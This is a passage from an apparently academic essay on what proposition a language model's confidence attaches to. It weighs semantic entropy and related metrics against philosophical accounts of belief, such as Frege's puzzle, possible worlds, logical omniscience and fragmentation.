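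Software has to break or merge such chains. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer only with the first member of each existing class, so the result can depend on the order in which the answers arrive. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, merges all answers connected by a chain of mutual entailments, which can put the two ends in one class. The practical effect of order may be small. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which groups computer programs by what they do, reshuffled the samples ten times and recomputed its scores. Scores from different runs correlated above 0.82 in all twelve comparisons and above 0.94 in ten of them. These correlations are reassuring for error detection, but they don't show which class a borderline answer belongs in.

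Answers that differ in detail also fail mutual entailment, because a specific claim entails a more general one but *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) notes that the reverse does not hold. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the sampled answers they show, one is "1998" and two are "1 October 1998". Their method split these into two classes and wrongly flagged the answer as arbitrary. Counting those three samples by class gives a confidence of 2/3 in the exact date and 1/3 in the year, but it makes no sense to be more confident in the date than in the year that contains it.

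They use a looser test for biographies, which they first break into single factual claims. Two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This groups "1998" with "1 October 1998". It would also group "1998" with "3 May 1998", which contradicts "1 October 1998". The looser test solves the problem of detail, but it links incompatible answers through a less detailed one.

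### Frege's puzzle

"Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for Venus, raise a deeper difficulty known as Frege's puzzle. Astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus, so a rational person can be certain that Hesperus is visible tonight while doubting that Phosphorus is. Gottlob Frege concluded that a name has a sense, which is a way of presenting the thing it refers to, and that these two names have different senses.

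The test of mutual entailment doesn't clearly settle whether two answers mean the same thing when they use different names for one person, because what anyone can infer from a sentence depends on what they already know. Suppose a model answers the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" with "George Eliot" half the time and "Mary Ann Evans" the other half. A judge who knows that these are the same person will count them as one answer and report a confidence of 1. This is correct if the model has the same information. If it doesn't, it treats the names as two candidates, and the figure should be 0.5 for each. AUROC would not reveal the mistake, because both answers are right.

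Using the model itself to group the sentences would fit the grouping to the model's information. But two models with different information would then group the same sentences differently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that different believers can share a proposition.

Many philosophers respond to the puzzle by treating propositions as more fine-grained than sets of possible worlds. On the structured account, propositions have parts, so "1+1=2" and "There is no greatest natural number" no longer express the same proposition.

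Philosophers disagree about what the parts of a proposition are. In their 1904 correspondence, Bertrand Russell told Frege that Mont Blanc itself, with its snowfields, is part of what someone asserts in saying how high it is. Frege held that only a sense could be part of a thought. If Russell is right, "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" both express a proposition made up of Venus and the property of being bright, and structure alone doesn't solve the puzzle. Frege's senses do separate the two. Nathan Salmon, who defends Russell's kind of proposition, replies that people can believe a proposition under one guise and fail to believe it under another. Credence would then depend on the guise as well as the proposition, and guises would explain much of what sentences explained on the simpler view.

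Frege's approach also has a drawback. He held that two sentences express different thoughts if someone who understands both could accept one and doubt the other. Saul Kripke described a Frenchman, Pierre, who accepts "Londres est jolie" from what he has heard about the city. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbors and rejects "London is pretty", never realizing that London is the city he knows as "Londres". Pierre seems to understand both sentences, so by Frege's test a sentence and its standard translation express different thoughts. Applied strictly, the test reduces almost every paraphrase class to a single sentence, and applying it more loosely requires someone to decide which misunderstandings count.

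### Degrees of sameness

Some researchers give up the idea that two answers must be either the same or different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as it separates "apple" from "house". Their method fills a table (a matrix) with the similarity of every pair of sampled answers and scales it so that its diagonal adds up to 1. It then takes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, λ:

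−Σ λ ln λ

For two equally common answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 nats when s = 0 and zero when s = 1. Semantic entropy can take only those two values here. If "apple" and "granny smith" have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33 nats. Nikitin and colleagues prove that their measure can reproduce semantic entropy for any grouping of answers into hard classes.

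To measure how similar two answers are, the method scores entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0, and adds the scores for the two directions. "1998" and "1 October 1998" would get 1.5 out of 2, and "Paris" and "Lyon" would get 0. The method then smooths the scores across the whole network of answers. In tests on 60 combinations of model and question set, it usually detected errors better than semantic entropy. With Llama 2 70B on one set of trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy.

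Some of this advantage probably comes from reducing the effect of the judge's mistakes. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, one version of kernel language entropy beat semantic entropy by 0.067 when both used entailment models. With the better comparison, the difference fell to 0.030.

Kernel language entropy gives a single uncertainty score for all the answers to a question together, but doesn't give a confidence for any particular answer. The score can therefore help a user decide whether to trust the model, but it doesn't identify a proposition in which the model has, say, 0.8 confidence.

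Another graded method keeps the classes but lets each answer belong partly to several. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, imagine a model that is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Sydney nine times and Canberra once. If each answer belonged to only one class, the classes would have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Their method measures how close each answer's vector is to the center of each class and gives weights of 0.87 and 0.13. This usefully makes the model look slightly less sure of a false answer, but the Sydney answers give no support to Canberra. Two answers can be similar because they partly agree, like a year and a date within it, or because they are rival answers to the same question, like Sydney and Canberra.

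## The view that confidence attaches to sets of possibilities and follows entailment

In the BSkyB example, grouping answers by mutual entailment gave a confidence of 2/3 in "1 October 1998" and 1/3 in "1998". This mistake doesn't arise if confidence attaches to sets of possible situations. Every situation in which the broadcaster launched its digital service on 1 October 1998 is also one in which it did so in 1998, so all three sampled answers count toward the year. The year then gets a confidence of 1, and the date gets at least 2/3.

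The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis held that all propositions are sets of possible worlds. Someone who believes a proposition rules out the worlds outside the set.

Stalnaker also had a theory of belief that leads to this view, which Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain and then criticize in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*. Roughly, to believe something is to be in a state that, under ideal conditions, you are in only if it is true, and because it is true. If a thermometer shows 30 degrees only when the temperature is 30 degrees, then it also shows 30 only when the temperature is above 20. In the same way, a state that tracks a proposition tracks everything the proposition entails.

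### What follows for credence

On this view, a believer spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible worlds, and the credence in p is the share that falls on worlds where p is true. If p entails q, the worlds where q is true are all the worlds where p is true, plus any where q is true without p:

cr(q) = cr(p) + cr(q and not p) ≥ cr(p)

The inequality holds because the last term can't be negative. If the credence in a launch on 1 October 1998 is 0.7 and the credence in a launch on some other day that year is 0.2, the credence in a 1998 launch is 0.9. If p and q entail each other, neither can have a lower credence than the other, so their credences are equal.

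A believer therefore has a great many beliefs. Chalmers remarks that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, at least dispositionally (the belief is available even when it isn't active). A model that believes Paris is the capital of France would also believe that Paris is the capital or the moon is made of cheese. There are too many of these beliefs to write out, but on the possible-worlds view the probabilities of the worlds fix them all. Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, points out that if p entails q, then p and "p and q" are true in the same worlds. On this view, believing p is therefore the same as believing "p and q".

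The view fits standard probability theory, which also assigns numbers to sets of possibilities. It also explains action well. According to Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, people who believe something are disposed to act in ways that would get them what they want if their beliefs were true. A driver who swerves to avoid a moose believes that it is larger than a golf ball, though the driver has surely never put this into words, and nothing in the driver's head has to resemble that sentence. The mouse's map from the discussion of inner sentences fits the view too, since its content can be the set of worlds in which the surroundings are as the map represents them.

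### Logical omniscience

Suppose a researcher gives a model the prompt "2,021 is prime. True or False?" and the model assigns "True" a probability of 0.6. Because 2,021 is 43 × 47, the set of possible worlds in which it is prime is empty and must have probability 0. On this view, nobody can have a credence of 0.6 that 2,021 is prime, so the 0.6 can't be the model's credence in that claim.

This is a case of the problem of logical omniscience. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* uses the term for a class of closure conditions, one of which is that everyone knows every valid sentence, however long. The problem also affects beliefs about ordinary facts. Kipper and colleagues imagine Chip, who knows that the security code on his debit card is 107. Since 107 is prime in every possible world, the view implies that Chip believes his code is prime, even if he has never worked it out.

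Assuming logical omniscience also leads to bad advice. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) describes a case in which Dr. Watson has seconds to solve a hard logic puzzle before a bomb goes off, and the answer is on a note beside him. Standard decision theory treats him as already certain of the solution, so it implies that he would gain nothing by looking at the note. By the same reasoning, a language model would gain nothing by using a calculator before answering the question about 2,021.

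In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz warns against treating people's credences below 1 in necessary truths as an observed fact, because "credence" is a theoretical term. We observe people admitting that they don't know the 12th digit of π, or making stupid moves in chess. The warning also applies to the 0.6, because the researcher has observed only the probability of a token. A defender of possible worlds can try to explain that probability as a credence in something other than the arithmetic.

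### Believing each claim but not all of them

Full belief need not be closed under logic, even if credence never falls across an entailment. Suppose believing a claim means having a credence of at least 0.9 in it. If a model has a credence of 0.95 in each of ten independent claims, its credence in their conjunction is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so it believes each claim but not the conjunction. Even without independence, its credence that at least one claim is false is at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. This guarantees a credence of only 0.5 in the conjunction, well short of 0.9.

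If a single premise entails a conclusion, the conclusion's credence is at least as high as the premise's, so if the premise is above the threshold for belief, the conclusion is too. A conclusion that needs several premises can fall below the threshold even when each premise is above it, because their uncertainties add up. A model can therefore accept ten claims one at a time and reject their conjunction without contradicting itself.

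In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999999 of losing. Someone can reasonably believe of each ticket that it will lose, but "Every ticket will lose" is certainly false. The preface paradox is similar. In *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (Lai 2025), Anna has written a history book and believes everything she asserts in it, but she also knows she is fallible. If she concludes that the book contains an error, her beliefs can't all be true. Lai argues that no rational beliefs are really inconsistent in such a case. Describing the case in terms of credences leaves little to explain. If the book makes 300 independent claims and Anna has a credence of 0.99 in each, her credence that all of them are true is about 0.05.

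Some cases suggest that a fixed threshold is too simple. In an example from Mandelkern (2026, *Mind & Language*), Susie has 450 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 550 other people have one each. People naturally answer "no" when asked whether Susie will win, but "Susie" when asked who will win, even though their credence that she will win is 0.45 in both cases. A language model could give the same two answers for the same reason, so a researcher who looked only at its top answer to each question would find a contradiction that isn't in its credences.

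### Uncertainty about what a sentence says

Stalnaker's first response to logical omniscience was that people who seem unsure of a necessary truth are really unsure what a sentence means. Schwarz gives the example of someone who knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but not whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature. This person is unsure only about the Fahrenheit scale. On this account, the model's 0.6 is a credence that the sentence "2,021 is prime" expresses a truth. It does in some possible worlds, because people could have used those words differently.

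That fairly describes what a true-or-false prompt measures, but accepting it concedes a lot to the sentence view and doesn't remove the problem. Stalnaker considered someone who knows that each axiom of a logical system expresses a truth and that its rules lead only from truths to truths. It follows that every theorem expresses a truth, so if this person's knowledge is closed under entailment, they know that too. Similarly, a model may correctly explain what "prime" means and what each digit of "2,021" stands for. Those facts about language entail that "2,021 is prime" is false.

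Schwarz gives a chess example in which language hardly matters. A poor player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knew where the opponent's bishop could go and what each reply would allow, but hadn't put the information together. Explaining the moves would teach the player no new fact.

### Impossible worlds

Another way to allow for the 0.6 is to add impossible worlds, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka defended. The model can then put 0.6 of its probability on worlds in which 2,021 is prime, and two sentences that are true in all the same possible worlds can have different credences.

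Schwarz objects that it is hard to tell what such a world would be like. The chess player who thought the move was safe doesn't seem to have had in mind a world in which the bishop couldn't move, or one in which its move wasn't a threat. Another problem is that if any combination of sentences can be true at a world, the account allows someone to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, even though the first entails the second.

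An obvious remedy is to require credences to respect obvious entailments and leave the others alone. Elga and Rayo prove that this can't work. Take a chain of sentences A₁ to Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next. Respecting each step means that

cr(A₁) ≤ cr(A₂) ≤ … ≤ cr(Aₙ)

so cr(A₁) ≤ cr(Aₙ), however hard it is to see that A₁ entails Aₙ. A long proof is often just such a chain. Anyone whose credences respect every obvious step at once will therefore respect the whole proof.

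Putting credences on such finely divided possibilities also brings back the problem of wording. Elga and Rayo describe someone who can press a piano key with the ring finger of the left hand. "Use second finger from left" and "use fourth finger from right" describe the same act, but if the person's credences are incoherent, the act may look better under one description than under the other. The theory needs a rule for choosing the description, much as the Minimal Assent Connection needs one for wording the question.

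### Beliefs in separate fragments

Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs. Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each consistent, which guided him in different situations. Stalnaker used fragments to explain failures of deduction. If the premises are in different fragments, a person can believe each one without believing what they jointly entail.

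Elga and Rayo turn this into a theory of credence. They represent a person by a table that pairs each kind of situation with its own coherent credence function. In their example, someone tries to complete an English word with four blanks followed by M and T. The person would immediately agree that "dreamt" ends in MT, but can't think of the word while looking at the blanks. The person's table assigns high credence to "dreamt" being an English word with that spelling for situations where someone has mentioned the word, and low credence for working on the puzzle unprompted.

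In their model, thinking makes logical information available a little at a time. Watson can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a complicated sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

At first he thinks it might be true. Then he works out that the opening part amounts to S, and next that the rest amounts to W without S. Each step rules out worlds in which "and", "or" and "not" do not work in the standard way in the sentences he is considering. By the end, his credence that the whole sentence is true is 0, and he declines the bet. The theory therefore still relies on Stalnaker's idea that logical ignorance is ignorance about language, but it no longer treats all the information about language as available at once.

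Bjerring and Tang argue that the problem of logical omniscience recurs within each fragment. If someone understands a few premises and knows the general rules of inference in one fragment, that fragment must also contain every conclusion that follows from them, however complicated. A defender could divide the mind further, so that no fragment contains both the premises and the rules. But then someone might accept "Rome is hot" and "If Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" and still not accept "There are many fountains in Rome". Elga and Rayo avoid some of this by limiting the logical information to sentences the person is attending to. This works less well for a logic student who knows the rule in its general form, or for a language model that can state it.

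Schwarz thinks fragments are promising but too crude, because people can often combine two or three pieces of information but not seven or eight. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes how information is divided into fragments from limits on how a thinker processes it. The 2,021 case seems to be mostly about processing, because a model may have no fragment in which 2,021 is composite until it does the multiplication.

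### Belief relative to a question

Seth Yalcin's proposal, as Mandelkern presents it, makes belief relative to a question. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. For example, an absent-minded detective believes that the butler did it and has overlooked the chauffeur. The detective has a settled belief relative to the question of whether the butler did it, but not relative to the question of whether it was the butler, the chauffeur or someone else.

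This proposal seems well suited to language models, since a prompt usually asks a question. But "Is 2,021 prime?" has the same answer in every possible world, so it doesn't divide the worlds at all, and the proposal doesn't allow a credence of 0.6. Kipper and colleagues find a similar problem with Chip's security code. "The code is prime" is a partial answer to "What's the code?", so if Chip believes, relative to that question, that the code is 107, the proposal implies that he also believes it is prime.

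They add that some failures depend on things other than the question. Chip might recognize his code in a multiple-choice list but be unable to fill in a blank. In chess, players can see the position at a glance but may be unable to work out whether there is a forced checkmate, even though that question has only two answers and describing the position takes about 133 bits. The difficulty is the time the calculation takes, not how finely the question divides the possibilities.

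Kipper and colleagues propose instead that believing something means being disposed to use a procedure that leads to the right actions in the circumstances normal for that belief. Someone who believes that 294 is divisible by 6 usually also believes that it is divisible by 2, because the standard way of checking the first includes checking the second, but someone who has memorized the multiples of 6 might not. A language model's credences in a claim and its consequence might likewise agree only when the same computation produces both. This is probably the most realistic of the proposals, but it gives up the idea that entailment alone makes confidence in a claim carry over to its consequences.

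### Prompts as fragments

Fragmentation is the repair that best describes a model whose answer depends on the prompt. Each kind of prompt can have its own row in the table. A prompt that mentions 43 × 47 could lower the model's confidence that 2,021 is prime, just as mentioning "dreamt" helps with the crossword. In another paper, Elga and Rayo compare an ordinary phone book with one ordered by number. Both contain the same information, but a person's number is easy to find only in the ordinary one.

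Chalmers describes a similar pattern in language models. After researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called ...", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". The edit carried over to some consequences of the new claim, but not to one that required going from Rome to the tower. The editing method also seemed to treat "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately, which suggests that the language of a prompt may matter too.

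Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, describe a language model as a mixture of views rather than a single coherent one, and treat each prompt as a sample from a different world. They put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question and measured how much the model's answers changed. For example, they put the remark that artists can release an EP in any year before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. Stable answers were more likely to be correct. On arithmetic problems, stability separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.917 across 16 models, compared with 0.861 for agreement among repeated answers to the original prompt. On short factual questions, the figures were 0.823 and 0.792.

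These results fit the idea that many prompts can reach the same stored information, but they fit equally well with the idea that irrelevant text disturbs a model more when the question is hard. If a remark about EPs can put a model in a different fragment, almost any change to a prompt could do so.

That would make the theory untestable. Suppose a model gives confidences between 0.6 and 0.9 for ten English wordings of a claim and 0.3 for a French one. With a separate fragment for each prompt, any eleven numbers would fit. Elga and Rayo acknowledge the worry that a table with conditions this narrow would be a "laundry-list" of dispositions, and they want conditions broad enough to describe behavior systematically. They also don't equate what a person believes overall with the credence in any one row. The struggling puzzle solver still believes that "dreamt" is a word, because most of that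 person's behavior fits the belief. By the same reasoning, a low number after one prompt doesn't show that a model lacks a belief, and a badly fragmented model may have no single credence in the claim.

Researchers can still test the view if they choose the fragments before they see the answers. If they assign all English prompts to one fragment and all French prompts to another, the ten English wordings should get the same confidence, and a spread from 0.6 to 0.9 would be evidence against either that division or the readout. They can also test coherence by putting the related sentences in one prompt. If a model then gives 0.5 to "it is sunny and windy" but 0.4 to "it is sunny", different fragments can't explain the difference, because both numbers come from the same situation.

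## The view that no single proposition is the object of a model's confidence

A fragmented model may have no single credence in a claim, so its confidence may also have no single proposition as its object. Skeptics think the numbers researchers get from models may not measure a credence in anything. Pluralists think the numbers do measure something. In their view, researchers choose when to count two sentences as expressing the same proposition, and different choices can be right for different uses.

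### Whether the numbers measure a credence

Keeling and Street make the skeptical case with three claims. First, scientists who attribute credences to models mean it literally. Second, models plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Third, even if models have credences, current techniques may not track them, in which case most of the credences scientists have reported could be wrong.

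Keeling and Street argue that scientists mean it literally when they say "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*," and they rule out two other readings. Scientists attribute confidence in claims about films and cities, not just about tokens, so the sentence isn't shorthand for a fact about which token comes next. It also doesn't mean only that the model produces a useful number, though that would be enough for someone who wants warnings about unreliable answers. Many of these scientists want models to be honest about their own confidence, not just to imitate a well-calibrated person, and that aim makes sense only if the model's confidence is something other than the number it produces.

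The best evidence that models have credences would be an ability that credences explain better than anything else. Some models can find their way around a simulated space by text commands and then describe it. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. A probe that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true isn't enough evidence either. Keeling and Street point out that the probe would also succeed if the activations encoded desires and most of what the model desired happened to be true.

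Sampled answers show their doubts about measurement most clearly. Suppose a model gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.8 and "Tarantino" 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Fincher's probability becomes 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and 0.67 at temperature 2. Another common setting samples only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their combined probability to pass a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer is always Fincher. If the model has a credence, it should depend on the model's weights rather than the user's settings.

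Keeling and Street concede that one combination of sampling settings isn't arbitrary, the temperature used in training (usually 1) with no tokens excluded. But they still see no positive reason to think that how often a model gives an answer reveals a credence. A stated percentage is also sampled, so a model that reports 75% might have reported 90% on another try.

These are good reasons not to treat any single number as a model's credence, but weaker reasons to think that the numbers have no common source. Keeling and Street suggest that a person's reports would also scatter around their credence, and we don't usually conclude from this that people have no credences.

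### Four standards for a belief

Skeptics need to say what would count as finding a belief in a model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for treating something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. If nothing in a model meets them, they think it probably isn't very useful to say that the model has beliefs.

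Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Neither standard requires a rule for when two sentences express the same proposition, because a researcher can check the test sentences one at a time as long as each is true or false.

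Use requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user choosing whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. The researcher shifts the model's activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. Because the recommendation doesn't repeat the sentence, the test requires some idea of what the sentence implies for the user's choice, but not an exact rule for individuating propositions.

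Coherence does require a proposition as the object of confidence. Credences must obey the probability axioms, at least roughly, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded without a change of meaning. Testing for the second requires deciding which rewordings keep the meaning. This is easy for one of Herrmann and Levinstein's pairs, "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", which describe the same arrangement.

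They also say that if a model had very different beliefs about "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", we wouldn't know what it really believed. But "smaller than or equal to" also holds between equal numbers, so the second sentence isn't strictly a paraphrase of the first. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in the first and 0.95 in the second. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, both sentences express the same necessary truth, and the model is incoherent. If propositions are more fine-grained than that, the second sentence makes a weaker claim, and a higher credence in it is reasonable. Researchers therefore can't use the coherence standard to choose between rules for individuating propositions, because whether a model counts as coherent depends on which rule they have already adopted.

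Herrmann and Levinstein also worry that accuracy and coherence don't single out truth. Almost every sentence that is safe to use in a test is either true and widely believed or false and widely rejected. A score of 0.9 for "Paris is the capital of France" might therefore be confidence that Paris is the capital or confidence that most Westerners believe it is. These propositions are different under all three rules, including the possible-worlds rule, because most Westerners could be wrong.

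### Aiming at the truth

Hofweber and colleagues argue that some models have no beliefs at all, even if their internal states represent the world. On this account, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, even if the belief gives them more confidence in the kitchen. Imagining being the head chef also represents the world, but it isn't a mistake if it's false.

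Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, doesn't seem to create states of that kind. A state in a pretrained model works properly if it helps to predict the next token. A simplified and inaccurate picture of the world might help more than an accurate one, and then being false would not be a defect. So Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training generally has no beliefs.

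Further training can change the function of the states. If human raters reward true answers, training favors states that help produce them, and truth becomes part of the states' function. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera might have the same effect, and so might pretraining it on text chosen for being true, though not on text that merely happens to be true. They admit that raters can reward only what the raters believe to be true, so the connection to truth may be too indirect to support the argument.

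If this view is right, what a model is confident of can change with its training. A probability of 0.9 on "Paris" is best understood as confidence about how a text continues before the model is trained for truthfulness, but it may be closer to confidence about France afterward. I don't expect a sharp boundary between the two, since raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise and elegant.

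Herrmann and Levinstein argue that we can't generally infer how a system does something from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps. Chalmers similarly suggests that predicting text as well as possible may require mostly true beliefs about the world. These are convincing reasons to think that pretraining can produce states that track the truth. Hofweber and colleagues accept that it can, but deny that truth is the purpose of those states. Whether belief requires such a purpose is a question about the concept of belief, which experiments on models are unlikely to settle.

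Their argument also affects how to interpret contradictions. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a pretrained model that gives more than 50% to both a claim and its negation may be representing that text correctly. If a model later trained for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may be failing to be rational, or it may still be modeling inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues think that telling these explanations apart would require pretraining models on text whose consistency researchers control.

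### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Other philosophers have less demanding accounts of belief. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a pattern of dispositions, much like a personality trait. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed, for example, to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, and to think less of a friend's taste for wearing them. On this view, it doesn't matter what produces the pattern. Schwitzgebel thinks the pattern for full belief includes conscious experiences, so he uses "belief*" for a version that leaves them out and could apply to a language model.

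On Schwitzgebel's account, a model believes* a claim if, when asked directly, it consistently outputs the claim or "text strings of similar content". It should also bring the claim up when relevant, rarely deny it, draw its straightforward consequences, and keep doing this unless it gets new evidence. The account therefore groups paraphrases together and includes only easy entailments. A model can believe* that a number is 2,021 without believing* that it is composite. "Similar content" is vague, but Schwitzgebel considers the vagueness of his conditions an advantage.

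In March 2025, he found that models often failed these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes eggs to waffles. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it said iron and then, in the same answer, cobalt, which is correct. Those models are now old, and even then he found them very stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France. To decide where belief* ends, he recommends asking whether the attribution is "good enough, in the relevant respects, for the purposes at hand".

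Pluralists can apply the same advice to individuation. A programmer needs the exact string, because one wrong character can break a program. A tourist who asks for the capital of France needs only the city's name, so the paraphrase rule is suitable. Someone who wants only the year BSkyB launched its digital service should count "1 October 1998" toward 1998, as the possible-worlds rule does. These three people can measure the same model's confidence in different ways without disagreeing.

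A choice of this kind is hard to avoid. Chalmers wants to build systems that log an AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes, a project he calls thought logging. An entry might record a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win a game of chess. He borrows a format from David Lewis in which each entry identifies a proposition by a sentence that expresses it in a given context. The log's designer has to decide which sentence to write and whether two similar sentences need separate entries.

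Theories of what mental states represent narrow the choice of proposition. According to Chalmers, most of them appeal to information, use or both. On the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. For example, some neurons represent edges because they fire when edges are present. On the use principle, a state represents what the processing and behavior it produces are directed at. Chalmers thinks the information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while the use principle handles them better but often leaves the content indeterminate.

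The information in a model's internal state and the model's use of it can agree and still not determine a single proposition. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Probes predicted from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Chalmers adds that when researchers changed the activations for a black tile on square e4 to those for a white one, the model made moves that suited the altered board. So the model seems to represent that there is a black tile on e4. But nobody had told it about colors, and Black always moves first in Othello, so the same evidence also fits the proposition that the player who moved first holds e4.

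*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the general point that many propositions could describe one belief, and that there may be no deeper truth about which one the believer holds. It uses Quine's phrase "indeterminacy of translation" for this. Goldstein and Levinstein mention, but don't pursue, the more radical possibility that models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no definite fact about how our concepts of mind apply to them.

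Chalmers also worries that what researchers find inside a model may concern words more than concepts. The editing method that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and that handled "Cheese" and "Fromage" separately, identifies a stored fact almost entirely by its effects on later output. He concludes that the method doesn't seem to reveal a robust representation of the proposition. A pluralist could say that the edit changed the model's confidence in some English sentences but not in the French ones, so the string rule describes this case better. The model was GPT-J, from 2021, and newer models may well connect the two languages better.

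### Testing the choice by prediction

People's reports of their beliefs also depend on context. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous may not say so to a friend who has just bought a pair. Chalmers compares cases where a model's answer depends on the prompt to what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, in which a person has no definite belief, though perhaps one relative to a context. The comparison with people has limits, because a person may keep quiet out of tact, but there is no comparable reason for a model to give different probabilities after two wordings of the same question.

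Some of the variation may arise because models change their minds as they reason. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities depended on which reasoning came before, which is consistent with this explanation. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. If so, two conversations that give different answers may be more like two people disagreeing than one person being inconsistent.

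Indeterminacy in some cases also doesn't make every case indeterminate. People argue about who counts as an extravert without doubting that some people are. If every wording of the claim about Paris gets between 0.88 and 0.92, the model is about 90% confident under any of the rules. The choice of rule matters only when the rules give different numbers, as they may for "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans".

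Researchers can test how well the choice predicts what a model will do, so it isn't arbitrary even when it matters. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single degree of belief predicts a model's answers by giving nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, some to elicit a judgment of how likely something was and others to elicit a decision.

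Several prompts posed the same decision in different terms. A model might have to act if the probability p was above one third, or if missing a true case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Or it might have to decide whether to take a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. The bet is worth taking when

2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3

so a consistent decision-maker who cares only about the average result would use the same threshold in all three versions. Weaker models often demanded a higher probability when the decision was a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

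For highly capable models, one number per case, inferred from some of the answers, ranked the rest correctly in 80 to 95% of comparisons. Adding a second number per case brought no detectable improvement. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. These results weaken Keeling and Street's doubts about stated confidence, at least for strong models and yes-or-no questions. They also contrast with the results for the small Qwen models described earlier, whose stated confidence was almost unrelated to their bets.

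The experiment shows that many answers can depend on one degree of confidence, but it doesn't identify the proposition. The 16 prompts varied the task while the description of the patient or the game stayed the same. A researcher could use the same method to compare rules of individuation. They would fit one number to each wording of a claim, then one number to all the paraphrases together, and see which predicts new answers better. If the shared number does just as well, there is no reason to give the model a separate confidence in each wording. If it also predicts what the model will say about the claim's logical consequences, that would support the possible-worlds rule, at least for the kind of consequences tested.

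## Whether confidence stays the same when the wording changes

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 when asked "Is Paris the capital of France?" and 0.6 when asked "Is France's capital Paris?" This difference is consistent with the sentence view, but on the paraphrase and possible-worlds views it is an error in the model or the readout. A defender of fragments can accept both numbers but has to explain why two such similar prompts belong to different fragments.

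Agreement between the two numbers wouldn't refute the sentence view, since separate credences can coincide, though widespread agreement would make it less plausible.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

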